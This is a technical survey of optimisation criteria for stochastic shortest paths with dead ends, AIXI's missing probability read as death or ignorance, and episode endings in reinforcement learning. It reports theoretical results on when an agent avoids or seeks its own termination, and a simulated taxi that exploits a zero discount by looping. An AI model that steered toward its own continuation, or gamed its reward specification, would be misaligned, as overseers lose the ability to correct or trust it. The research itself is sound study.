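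Suppose a driver can take one of two routes to a town, and every step costs 1 until she gets there. Route A takes 10 steps and route B takes 2. On the last step, she reaches the town with probability 0.9 on route A and 0.5 on route B. Otherwise she gets stuck in mud forever, and each step still costs 1. The table compares the routes under five criteria.

| Criterion | Route A | Route B | Better route |
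|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | ∞ | ∞ | Neither |
| Expected cost given success | 10 | 2 | B |
| Expected cost with a penalty D for getting stuck | 10 + 0.1D | 2 + 0.5D | A if D > 20 |
| Discounted probability of success, E[γ^T] | 0.9γ^10 | 0.5γ² | A if γ > 0.929 |
| Probability of success first, then cost | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |

### A price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues proposed two criteria, one of which replaces the cost that accumulates forever in a dead end with a single penalty D. In their example, someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly get her there in time. A regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but riskier. If she misses the concert, she loses only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight may be the better choice.

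Charging D only in dead ends can make a state look worse than a dead end even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. Let D = 20, and suppose the only action in some state costs 2.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is 2.1 + 0.9·20 = 20.1, compared with 20 from a dead end. For every D, one can construct a problem with such a state.

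Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up in any state. The Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a)·J(s′) ] }.

Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal at cost D. Some policy then reaches the goal with certainty, so the usual theory of shortest paths applies. The driver gives up at once if D is below 4, takes route B if D is between 4 and 20, and takes route A if D is above 20.

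At D = 20 both routes have an expected cost of 12, although one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Kolobov and colleagues use a similar tie to show that a penalty controls the probability of success only indirectly. They also show that in any given finite problem a large enough D maximizes the probability of success. They know of no principled way to find such a D in advance, but the value they chose by inspection, 500, was large enough in all 21 of their test problems.

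Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that no single D works for every problem. With D = 500, for example, route B becomes better than route A when route A takes more than 202 steps.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, object that a penalty can favor routes that fail at low cost. In their example, a safe route always reaches the goal and costs 20. A risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails at a cost of 5. With a penalty of D = 10, the risky route has an expected cost of 0.4·25 + 0.6·(5 + 10) = 19, less than the safe route's 20, even though it succeeds less often and costs more when it succeeds.

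The example depends on applying the penalty D only in dead ends. If the agent may give up anywhere, she gives up at the start and incurs a penalty of 10. The risky route is then never best, because giving up is best when D is below 20 and the safe route is best when D is above 20.

Penalties also suit programs that learn from experience. In *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Pereira and de Barros (2026) built a version of Q-learning with a finite penalty and report that it clearly outperformed discounted methods on grid navigation and planning tasks with dead ends.

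### Discounting the cost of being stuck

Discounting also makes the cost of every policy finite. The driver incurs a cost of 1 per step until she reaches the town at time T, so minimising her discounted cost means maximising E[γ^T], the discounted probability of success. Route A is better if 0.9γ^10 > 0.5γ², which simplifies to γ^8 > 5/9, or γ > 0.929.

In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) objects that this criterion includes the costs of runs that never reach the goal, so minimizing it can favor policies that fail. For instance, if the mud costs nothing once the driver is stuck, route B has the lower discounted cost for every γ, because she incurs no cost after two steps whether or not she arrives.

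The same thing can happen without discounting. In an example by Teichteil-Königsbuch, one action has a cost of −1 and usually leads to a dead end with no further cost. The policy that uses this action reaches the goal with probability 0.05 and has an expected cost of −0.9. Another policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and has an expected cost of 1.1. Both expected costs are finite, so minimising expected cost is well defined, but it selects the first policy, which rarely reaches the goal.

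Freire and Delgado prove that no single discount factor γ below 1 guarantees the policy with the best chance of success in every problem. With γ = 0.99, the driver would switch to route B if route A took 61 steps or more.

### Success first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues argue that no finite penalty for failure is reasonable for a climber on Mount Everest, because failure means death. Their second criterion therefore maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among the policies that achieve the maximum. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same order of priorities in the same year. Both papers calculate expected cost only over the runs that reach the goal.

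When costs are positive, the calculation has two stages. The first finds P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that would lower it. The second stage removes the dead ends and replaces the probability of moving from s to s′ with

p(s′ | s, a)·P*(s′)/P*(s).

This is the probability of the move given that the agent eventually succeeds. For each remaining action, these probabilities add up to 1. The result is an ordinary shortest path problem, whose solution minimises the cost given success.

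Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the probability of success and the cost given success are finite for every stationary policy in a finite model, regardless of the signs of the costs or where the process can get stuck. Before reaching the goal, a successful run visits only states from which the policy can still succeed. The probability of remaining among these states for n steps falls geometrically with n, so very long successful runs contribute almost nothing.

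*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) also puts the probability of success first, but it counts the costs of failed runs up to the dead end. This can change the choice between equally safe policies. Suppose two plans each succeed with probability ½ and every step costs 1. The early plan has its risky step first, followed by ten more steps if that step succeeds. The late plan has ten steps, and the last one is risky. The late plan is better if only successful runs count, with a cost of 10 against 11, but the early plan is better if failed runs count too, with an expected cost of 6 against 10.

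| Plan | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Early risk | 11 | 6 |
| Late risk | 10 | 10 |

The late plan is better if only successful runs count, and the early plan is better if all runs count. A penalty D adds D/2 to the second column for both plans, so the early plan remains better under that criterion however large D is. The two plans are therefore a counterexample to the statement by Kolobov and colleagues that, for a large enough D, the finite penalty and the success-first criterion have exactly the same optimal policies. A large penalty does ensure the highest probability of success, but among policies that tie on that probability, it can select a different one from the success-first criterion.

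Freire and Delgado object to the strict priority itself, because it can require an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in safety. In their example, someone wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. She can walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge, or walk a shorter distance and swim. Each stroke takes her one metre across with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries her one metre downstream. If the river is four metres wide and she enters it 50 metres above the waterfall, her probability of going over is below 10^−30, but the success-first criterion still requires her to walk to the bridge.

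### A bounded value for cost

Freire and Delgado's criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), evaluates a policy by the expected score of its runs. A run with total cost C scores u(C), plus a constant K if it reaches the goal. The function u decreases with cost but stays within a range of fixed width R. If K is larger than R, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever their costs.

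This doesn't mean that a policy with a higher probability of success always wins, but it limits how much success an agent will give up to save costs. A policy that succeeds with probability P′ can beat one that succeeds with a higher probability P only if

P′/P > K/(R + K).

With K = R, for example, a policy must succeed at least half the time to beat one that is certain to succeed. The limit is the same in every problem, whereas the effect of a given D or γ depends on how long the routes are.

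For the driver, P′/P is 5/9, so with R = 1, a K of 1.25 or more rules out route B whatever the routes cost. At their actual costs, a smaller K is enough. Freire and Delgado use u(C) = e^(−0.1C) in their experiments, which gives the infinite cost of being stuck a utility of 0. Route A then scores 0.9(e^−1 + K) and route B scores 0.5(e^−0.2 + K), so route A is better if K is above 0.196.

An optimal policy may depend on how much the agent has already spent. With K = 0.1, the driver prefers route B at the start. If she has spent 7 when she reaches the fork, she prefers route A, because further cost then lowers u by less while the value of arriving is still 0.1. Freire and Delgado therefore add the accumulated cost to the state and compute the values backwards from a maximum cost.

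### Averaging over the successes

The expected cost given success is 10 for route A and 2 for route B, so this measure favours route B, which fails half the time. The measure makes more sense when the question is conditional. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. One is how long a computer program that may run for ever can take on average, given that it terminates. The other is the expected cost of repairs after a particular fault, given that the fault occurs.

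The partial expectation is the average reward over all runs, counting those that never reach the goal as 0. Dividing it by the probability of reaching the goal gives the conditional expectation, which is the average reward over only the runs that reach the goal. Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, recommend the partial expectation for rewards that the agent collects along the way but keeps only if it reaches the goal.

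For the driver, who only has costs, the partial expectation is −9 on route A and −1 on route B. Staying at home scores 0 and beats both. Piribauer and Baier can correct this with a "bias" b, a bonus for every arrival. The routes are then worth 0.9(b − 10) and 0.5(b − 2), so route A is better if b is above 20. This is also the threshold for the penalty D, because a bonus for arriving is equivalent to a sure payment combined with an equal penalty for failing. (The penalty criterion also counts the costs of failed trips, but these contribute 1 to the expected cost of either route.)

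A game adapted from Baier and colleagues shows why a player may need to remember what she has collected. It starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, she gets 10 and goes to the goal. On tails, she can choose before each round whether to go to the goal with what she has collected or play the round. Each round adds 1 to her total and then traps her with probability ½. Suppose she plans to leave after n rounds.

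| Rounds after tails | Probability of success | Partial expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 5.25 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 0.5001 | 5.001 | 10.0005 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The player maximises the partial expectation by leaving after one or two rounds. When she has collected nothing, she has nothing to lose by playing. Once she has 2, another round gives her an even chance of 3 or nothing, so she should leave. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the number of rounds played, so the state has to include her total.

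To maximise the conditional expectation, she must play 12 rounds, which she survives with probability 1/4,096. Failures are left out of the average, so a success with a low total would only pull it down. The conditional expectation of a policy exceeds a number θ exactly when its partial expectation with a bias of −θ is positive. Here the best θ is just above 10, so arriving with 3 counts as a loss of about 7, while getting trapped counts as 0. The player should therefore risk the trap until her total exceeds θ by at least 1.

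Her best decision after tails also depends on the prize for heads, which she can no longer win. If that prize were 0, she should leave after two rounds. Conditioning on the outcome of the whole run, unlike conditioning on survival at each step, makes the best decision in one branch of the game depend on the prizes in another, even though the branches can't affect each other. If the game started after tails, its conditional expectation would be n, which has no maximum.

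### How hard the calculation is

Baier and colleagues prove that when all rewards are nonnegative and the highest conditional expectation is finite, the agent can stop counting her total reward once it reaches a "saturation point". From then on, she can just maximise her probability of success. But the saturation point may be very high. If the prize for heads is 2^k, writing the game down takes a number of digits proportional to k, but the agent has to count to 2^k + 2.

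They also show that deciding whether the conditional expectation can exceed a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. This is true even if the process can never return to an earlier state. The best value and an optimal policy can be found in exponential time, while the ordinary shortest path problem takes polynomial time.

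Piribauer and Baier allow rewards of both signs, which makes the problem harder still. In their example, a player can stop at any time and go to the goal with her current total. Each time she plays instead, she wins 1 or loses 2 with equal probability. No policy that is certain to stop does better than stopping at once with 0.

But suppose she plays until she is k ahead. The probability p of ever being 1 ahead satisfies p = ½ + ½p³, because after losing 2 she has to gain 1 three times. The relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The partial expectation is k·p^k, which is 0.618 for k = 1, 0.764 for k = 2 and 0.708 for k = 3, so the best policy is to stop when she is 2 ahead. The game has no dead ends, since she can stop at any time, but under this policy she has probability 1 − p² ≈ 0.618 of playing for ever without reaching the goal.

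Its value, 2p², is irrational, whereas with nonnegative rewards the optimal values are rational. Her total can also fall without limit, so the saturation argument no longer works, and some problems require a policy with infinite memory. Piribauer and Baier show how to check in polynomial time whether the best partial or conditional expectation is finite and, if it is, how to approximate it to any desired accuracy in exponential time.

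### A minimum probability of success

Roche and colleagues keep the cost given success as the objective but require a minimum probability of success, which the operator chooses. Their motivating example is firefighting drones. A drone that crashes on the way doesn't help put out the fire, however long it flew, so the operator cares how many drones arrive and how quickly those drones get there.

If the driver requires a success probability of 0.5 or less, she takes route B. If she requires 0.9, she takes route A. For 0.7 she can toss a fair coin to choose the route. Her expected cost given success is then

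(½·0.9·10 + ½·0.5·2)/0.7 ≈ 7.1.

This is more than 6, the average of 10 and 2, because most of her successful trips use route A.

In general, the best policy again depends on the accumulated cost. Roche and colleagues describe an agent with a slow action and a fast one. The slow action costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The fast action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6; otherwise the agent enters a dead end. If the agent must succeed with probability 0.64, it can try the slow action once and then the fast one, and the runs that reach the goal cost about 5.84 on average. The best policy that chooses between the actions with the same probabilities at every attempt has an average of about 6.13.

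If costs are whole numbers and each run has a fixed budget, it is optimal to choose randomly at the start between at most two deterministic policies that can take the accumulated cost into account. To find these policies, Roche and colleagues subtract a number λ from the cost of every successful run, minimise the expected result subject to the safety requirement, and adjust λ until the minimum is 0. λ is then the lowest possible cost given success. The subtraction plays the same role as Piribauer and Baier's bias.

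Roche and colleagues compared their method with an older one that minimises the expected cost of all runs, with a penalty for dead ends, subject to the same safety requirement. In a test with 1,302 states, a car crosses a grid where it may get a flat tyre. With a penalty of 50, the older method chose a policy with a success probability of about 0.94 even when the operator required only 0.15. When the requirement was 0.02, both methods could match it, but the cost given success was 28.4 with the new method and 39.8 with the older one. They acknowledge that the older method was not designed to minimise this cost.

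The new method generally provides only about as much safety as the operator asks for, so she should not set the requirement lower than she wants. With GUBS, she cannot directly choose the probability of success, because the effect of K on it varies from problem to problem. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, offers a more tractable approximation for the same kind of problem.

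## Termination as missing probability (from 2016)

In Shapley's stopping games, the probabilities of the next state add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the game ends. A similar shortfall occurs in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The shortfall in AIXI is a by-product of how the agent predicts, and researchers disagree about what it means.

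### Predictions with a gap

At each step, the AIXI agent picks an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. It has no list of states, and its policy chooses each action based on the whole history h of actions and observations. An environment ν specifies the probability ν(e | h, a) that observation e follows history h and action a. An MDP is the special case where the current state is the only part of the history that matters.

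The agent doesn't know its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program of a certain kind can describe, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then maximises its expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture. But a program may produce a few observations and then halt, or keep computing forever without producing another. In that case its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. An assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure, and one whose probabilities always add up to 1 is a measure.

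Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can identify all the programs with gaps, so they cannot simply be excluded. Including them also has the advantage, explained in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), that the larger class contains universal elements, which dominate all the others. For each member of the class, a universal element gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A suitable mixture of the whole class is one of these elements, so the agent's own predictions have gaps too.

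### The gap as a probability of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. In environment μ, after history h and action a, this probability is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e μ(e | h, a).

If no observation arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, so the interaction stops. Any sequence of death probabilities can be represented this way.

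They prove that this is equivalent to adding a cemetery state, which they call a death state. To construct the new environment μ′, add an observation d with reward 0, give it the missing probability L(h, a), and let d follow with certainty at every step after its first appearance. The probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1. The value of a policy is the sum, over all times k and all histories up to k, of

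γ^k × (reward at time k) × (probability of the history).

A history without d has the same probability in μ and μ′, so it contributes the same amount to both sums. A history that ends in d contributes 0 to the second sum and doesn't appear in the first. The two values are therefore equal for every policy, so the same policies are optimal. The description of μ doesn't include a death reward, but leaving the missing probability out of the sum implicitly sets that reward to 0.

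### Zero as the worst reward or the best

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 must commit to one of two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step, but after each reward the next observation arrives with probability 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 0.8 per step and never ends. If death, meaning that no next observation arrives, has value 0, then A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9·0.5) ≈ 1.82 and B is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, so B is better.

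Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that A pays 0 and B pays −0.2. A is worth 0 and B is worth −2, so A is better. This is the reversal that a constant shift can cause in any process that may end. Martin and colleagues prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment:

- If all rewards are nonnegative, the agent never chooses an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a positive value.
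- If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever it can.

Certain death has value 0, which is the worst possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. The modeller can avoid this dependence on the reward range by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent with such rewards would terminate itself once it could. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be hazardous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to terminate itself is a difficult design problem.

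### What a survivor learns

An agent learning about its environment never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal prior weight to two versions of option A, the risky one above and a safe one that always continues. Each time it takes option A and survives, the odds in favour of the risky version halve. After it survives ten times, they are 1 to 1,024, even if the risky version is the true one.

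This affects its choices. At first, it values A at the average of 1.82 and 10, about 5.9, and prefers B. If it has to take A and survives two risky steps, the probability of the safe version rises to 0.8. It then values a fresh start on A at 0.8·10 + 0.2·1.82 ≈ 8.4, more than B's 8.

Martin and colleagues prove that this drift is general. For a risky environment μ, let μ_norm be the safe version obtained by dividing the probabilities of the next observation by their sum. As long as the agent survives, its belief in μ relative to μ_norm never rises, and it falls at every step that carried a risk of death. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying at the next step tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. When the true risk is always 0.5, this second result is vacuous as stated, because the agent has probability 0 of surviving forever. But their proof gives the same limit for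 almost every endless history that μ_norm generates.

The agent can still believe that some actions would kill it. Suppose one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. If the agent always takes the safe action, μ and μ_norm make the same predictions for the histories it sees, so it gets no evidence about whether jumping would be fatal.

### Counting only endless histories

The value used so far includes every reward the agent receives before it dies. Leike and Hutter (2015) pointed out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon was different. It multiplies the total reward of each complete m-step history by that history's probability and lets m go to infinity. They call this the iterative value, and the usual one the recursive value.

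The two agree if the process continues forever with probability 1. For option A they differ:

| Horizon m | Iterative: complete histories only | Recursive: all rewards received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.82 |

At m = 2, for example, the complete history has probability 0.5 and a total reward of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and their product is 0.95. If the agent dies before the second reward, the first one doesn't count.

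In a starker example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε once, then 0 forever. The first action brings more reward, but its iterative value is 0, so an agent that maximises the iterative value chooses the second.

They say that the iterative value in this sense "conditions on surviving forever", but conditioning normally means dividing by the probability of the condition, and the iterative value omits this step. If we divide each entry in the second column by the probability of surviving that long, we get 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, with a limit of 10. Option A then beats B, because the calculation no longer includes A's risk. The expected cost given success ignored failures in the same way.

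Solomonoff normalisation, which replaces μ with μ_norm, also gives 10. It conditions only on the next observation arriving, which can differ from conditioning on long-term survival. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the risky or the safe version of A. Solomonoff normalisation leaves the probability of each version at ½ and removes the later risk. Conditioning on survival for many steps puts almost all the probability on the safe version.

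In Leike and Hutter's example, the environment is certain to end after the first action, so normalising would mean dividing 0 by 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) allows an arbitrary choice of probabilities in such cases. The action's normalised value then depends on the probabilities chosen for rewards that had probability zero in the original environment.

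Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. The probabilities in either prediction can sum to less than one, and they interpret the shortfall for actions, too, as the probability that the agent dies. They define value recursively, so if an agent dies after two steps, its rewards from those steps count. They contrast this with the iterative definition in a 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, under which those rewards don't count. Both definitions multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so A is worth 0.18 under the recursive definition and 0 under the iterative one, while B is worth 0.8 under both.

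### Why the recursive value is easier to approximate

AIXI is not computable under either definition, but the recursive value is easier to approximate. If rewards are nonnegative, extending the horizon never lowers it, as the last column of the table shows. The iterative value can fall, because a history with high rewards so far may turn out to end.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses environments with a "conditional heaven" to show how much harder this makes the problem. At each step, the environment runs a search and gives a reward of 1 if the search succeeds. If a search never succeeds, the agent receives no further observations. Each successful search adds to the value under the recursive definition, but under the iterative definition these rewards add nothing to it unless all of the infinitely many searches succeed.

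Leike and Hutter prove that, for the recursive value and any ε > 0, some policy within ε of optimal is limit computable. A program can repeatedly revise its output until it settles on the action the policy takes, although there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For the iterative value, they construct versions of AIXI for which no limit-computable policy comes within a certain ε of optimal.

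### The gap as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should mean death. A program that stops producing observations may have nothing more to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They work out the consequences of both interpretations for agents whose goals need not be sums of rewards.

For the death interpretation, they assign a utility to every finite and infinite history. A semimeasure determines a unique probability distribution over these histories, in which the probability of ending at a finite history is the probability missing there. The value of a policy is its ordinary expected utility. If the utility of a finite history is the discounted sum of its rewards, this value is the recursive value. But a history that ends when a composer finishes a symphony could also have a higher utility than any of its continuations.

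They require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Their example resembles the ladder, where climbing one more rung before settling was always better.

For the ignorance interpretation, only infinite histories need a utility. A semimeasure now stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which for a nonnegative utility u is

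∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to ∞.

For an ordinary probability distribution, the Choquet integral is the expected utility. For a semimeasure, ν(u ≥ b) includes the probability missing after a finite history only if every continuation of that history has utility at least b. Suppose a policy leads to a utility of 10 with probability ½, and the other half of the probability is missing after a history whose continuations have utilities from 2 to 10. Then ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 2 and ½ for b between 2 and 10, so the integral is 2 + ½·8 = 6. This equals ½·10 + ½·2, the expected utility if the missing half goes to the worst continuation. In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility over all distributions in the set, and the agent picks the policy with the highest minimum.

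### The worst case depends on the possible rewards

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the rewards are nonnegative and 0 is one of them, the Choquet integral of the discounted sum equals the recursive value. The worst continuation then pays 0 forever, exactly like the death state of Martin and colleagues. For other sets of rewards, the two can differ. If the lowest possible reward is m, the worst continuation pays m per step and is worth 10m at γ = 0.9. The value V of option A therefore satisfies

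V = 1 + 0.9(½V + ½·10m).

| Lowest possible reward | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8.36 | 8 |
| −1 | −6.36 | 8 |

In the second row, A is better because even its worst continuation yields as much as B. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example, a "perilous" environment with rewards of 1 and 2, where the Choquet integral of the risky policy exceeds its recursive value.

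With the Choquet integral, shifting the rewards also no longer reverses which option is better. Adding c to every possible reward, including the lowest, raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ). If we subtract 1 from rewards between 0 and 1, a gap counts as −1 per step instead of 0. Option A is then worth −8.18 and B −2, so B is still better.

However, this approach can't represent the composer's preference for stopping. It always assigns a history that ends early the same utility as its worst continuation, so stopping can never be better than every continuation.

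### Bounds that only rise

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising sequence of lower bounds that converges to it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if its utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the probabilities of its histories are lower semicomputable. The optimal value is also lower semicomputable under the same conditions on the utility function and the environment.

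The worst-case rule makes this possible. As a program runs longer, its lower bounds on the probabilities of particular histories rise. This moves probability out of the gap, where it is assigned the worst possible utility, to histories that are at least as good, so the estimated value never falls.

Under the death interpretation, this can fail when some rewards are negative. The missing probability contributes zero reward from then on, so moving it to a history with further negative rewards lowers the estimate. The stronger property does not improve Leike and Hutter's result about nearly optimal policies, because limit computability of the value was already enough.

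### Whether to assume the worst

Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. Wyeth repeats this criticism in *AIXI with general utility functions*, an announcement of the paper. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that interpreting missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

If rewards can be anything from 0 to 1, the value of option A lies between 1.82 and 10, depending on how the missing probability is filled in. A is better than B if the continuations that fill it in give a reward of more than about 0.756 per step. The Choquet integral assigns these continuations a reward of 0 per step, and Solomonoff normalisation assigns them 1, the same as the steps that the environment does predict.

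As an alternative to pessimism, Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise. They note that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the predictions lower semicomputable.

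## Endings and time limits in reinforcement learning (from 2017)

No computer can run AIXI, so practical reinforcement learning programs instead improve a policy from recorded experience, usually in separate attempts called episodes. Every record has a last step, so the programmer has to decide what value to assign to the time after it.

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto model the end of an episode in the usual way, as entry into an absorbing state where all further rewards are zero. The same formula for total reward then covers tasks that end and tasks that don't, provided that the discount factor is below 1 or every episode ends. Won and lost games can share a terminal state because the reward for the last move differs.

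The designer still has to choose what counts as an ending. In one of the chapter's examples, a cart balances a pole, which is reset to upright after each fall. A fall can end the episode, or the task can continue indefinitely. Suppose each fall gives a reward of −1, every other step gives 0, γ = 0.99, and a policy always drops the pole on the 100th step of each attempt. If the first fall ends the episode, the policy's value is −0.99^99 ≈ −0.37. If the task continues, later falls count too, and the value is −0.99^99/(1 − 0.99^100) ≈ −0.58.

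The chapter also describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never improves. Its total reward is 1 no matter how long it takes to escape, so escaping faster does not increase the total.

### The ending in the learning rule

Many programs keep an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, they shift V(s) a little towards the target

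r + γ(1 − d)·V(s′),

where d is 1 if the move ended the episode and 0 otherwise. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. At an ending the target is r alone, because the absorbing state is worth 0. Without the flag d, the program would use an estimate for the terminal state that experience never corrects. If the simulation restarts automatically, s′ may even be the first state of the next episode, and the values of successive episodes would run together.

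*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) builds the ending into the discount factor. The discount γ(s, a, s′) depends on the transition, and the weight of a reward is the product of the discounts of all earlier transitions. An ending is a transition with discount 0, so all later rewards have weight 0. Such a transition can lead straight to the start of the next episode, so the model needs no absorbing state.

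White's example has three states in a row and a reward of −1 per step. Going right from state 3 ends the episode and takes the agent back to state 1. If this move has discount 0 and all others have discount 1, the values of states 1, 2 and 3 are −3, −2 and −1 for an agent that always goes right.

Attaching the discount to states instead of moves fails here. If every arrival in state 1 has discount 0, going left from state 2 also counts as an ending. Going left then appears to carry a penalty of 1 and going right a penalty of 2, so the agent goes left and never finishes. Adding a fourth state between the ending and the restart fixes this, but a learning program may then waste effort estimating that state's value.

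A simulated taxi in White's experiments made the same mistake. It had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with a penalty for each step and an extra penalty for turns. In one version, the discount was 0 whenever the taxi was at the pick-up point with the passenger on board. The taxi kept leaving the pick-up point and driving back, because each time it came back, the zero discount cut off all later penalties.

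With a discount of 0 on the pick-up move alone, the taxi delivered the passenger for a total reward of −8, having approached the passenger from a direction that required more turns afterwards. Raising that discount to 0.1 gave the later turns some weight and improved the total to −7.7.

A discount between 0 and 1 can again stand for a probability of continuing. White uses this for "options", which are subroutines that stop with probability β(s′) on arriving in state s′, so their discount is 1 − β(s′).

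This formulation lets one theory cover both tasks that end and tasks that don't. If the policy is certain to keep making moves with a discount below 1, its Bellman equation has exactly one solution, by the same block argument as for proper policies. White makes the stronger claim that each application of the Bellman operator brings two lists of values closer together, when the distance between them weights each state by how often the policy visits it.

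The three-state example is an exception. Suppose the agent always goes right and two lists differ by 1 in state 2 only. After one application, they differ by 1 in state 1 only. The agent visits states 1 and 2 equally often. The difference disappears after the next application. White's proof does work for a second weighting, which in this example gives more weight to states later in the episode.

### Cut-offs that are not endings

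Experimenters usually stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps and restart it, so that the program experiences varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of limit. Some are part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match, while others are only for the experimenter's convenience, and the task would otherwise have continued. Setting d = 1 at a limit of the second kind wrongly gives the future a value of 0.

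Suppose a machine pays 1 per step and never fails. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 100. An experimenter restarts it after every 100 steps, and the program, which can't see the clock, treats each restart as an ending. The target is then 1 on one step in 100 and 1 + 0.99V on the others. On average, the estimate settles where

V = 1 + 0.99·0.99·V,

which gives V ≈ 50.25. This is the value of the machine that fails with probability 0.01 per step.

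The error can reverse a choice. Suppose a second machine yields 1.5 per step but really fails with probability 0.01 at each step. It is worth about 75.4, less than the 100 of the first machine. With the 100-step limit, its episodes last 63.4 steps on average, so one step in 63.4 counts as an ending and the estimate is 58.6. The program now chooses the second machine, because the cut-offs lower the estimate more for the first machine, which reaches the limit in every episode.

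The apparent risk of termination also depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps and so sees the episode end there with probability 1/T per step. If it always left at once, it would never see an episode end there.

### Two remedies

If the time limit is part of the task, the state should include the remaining time, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. If it isn't, the program should use the ordinary target r + γV(s′) at the cut-off and set d = 1 only for true endings, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The results for the machine that never fails are as follows.

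| Treatment of the 100-step limit | Target at the limit | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| An ending, clock not in the state | 1 | 50.25 |
| An ending, clock in the state | 1 | 63.4 with 100 steps left, 1 with one step left |
| Not an ending | 1 + 0.99V | 100 |

A small example shows why the clock matters when the limit is real. An agent starts in state A, where staying earns nothing. Jumping to state B earns 1, but every later step in B costs 1, and there is no way back. The best plan is to jump on the last step. If the limit is three steps or more, an agent that can't see the clock can do no better than stay in A and get 0. (With a limit of two steps, it can earn ¼ on average by tossing a coin before each.)

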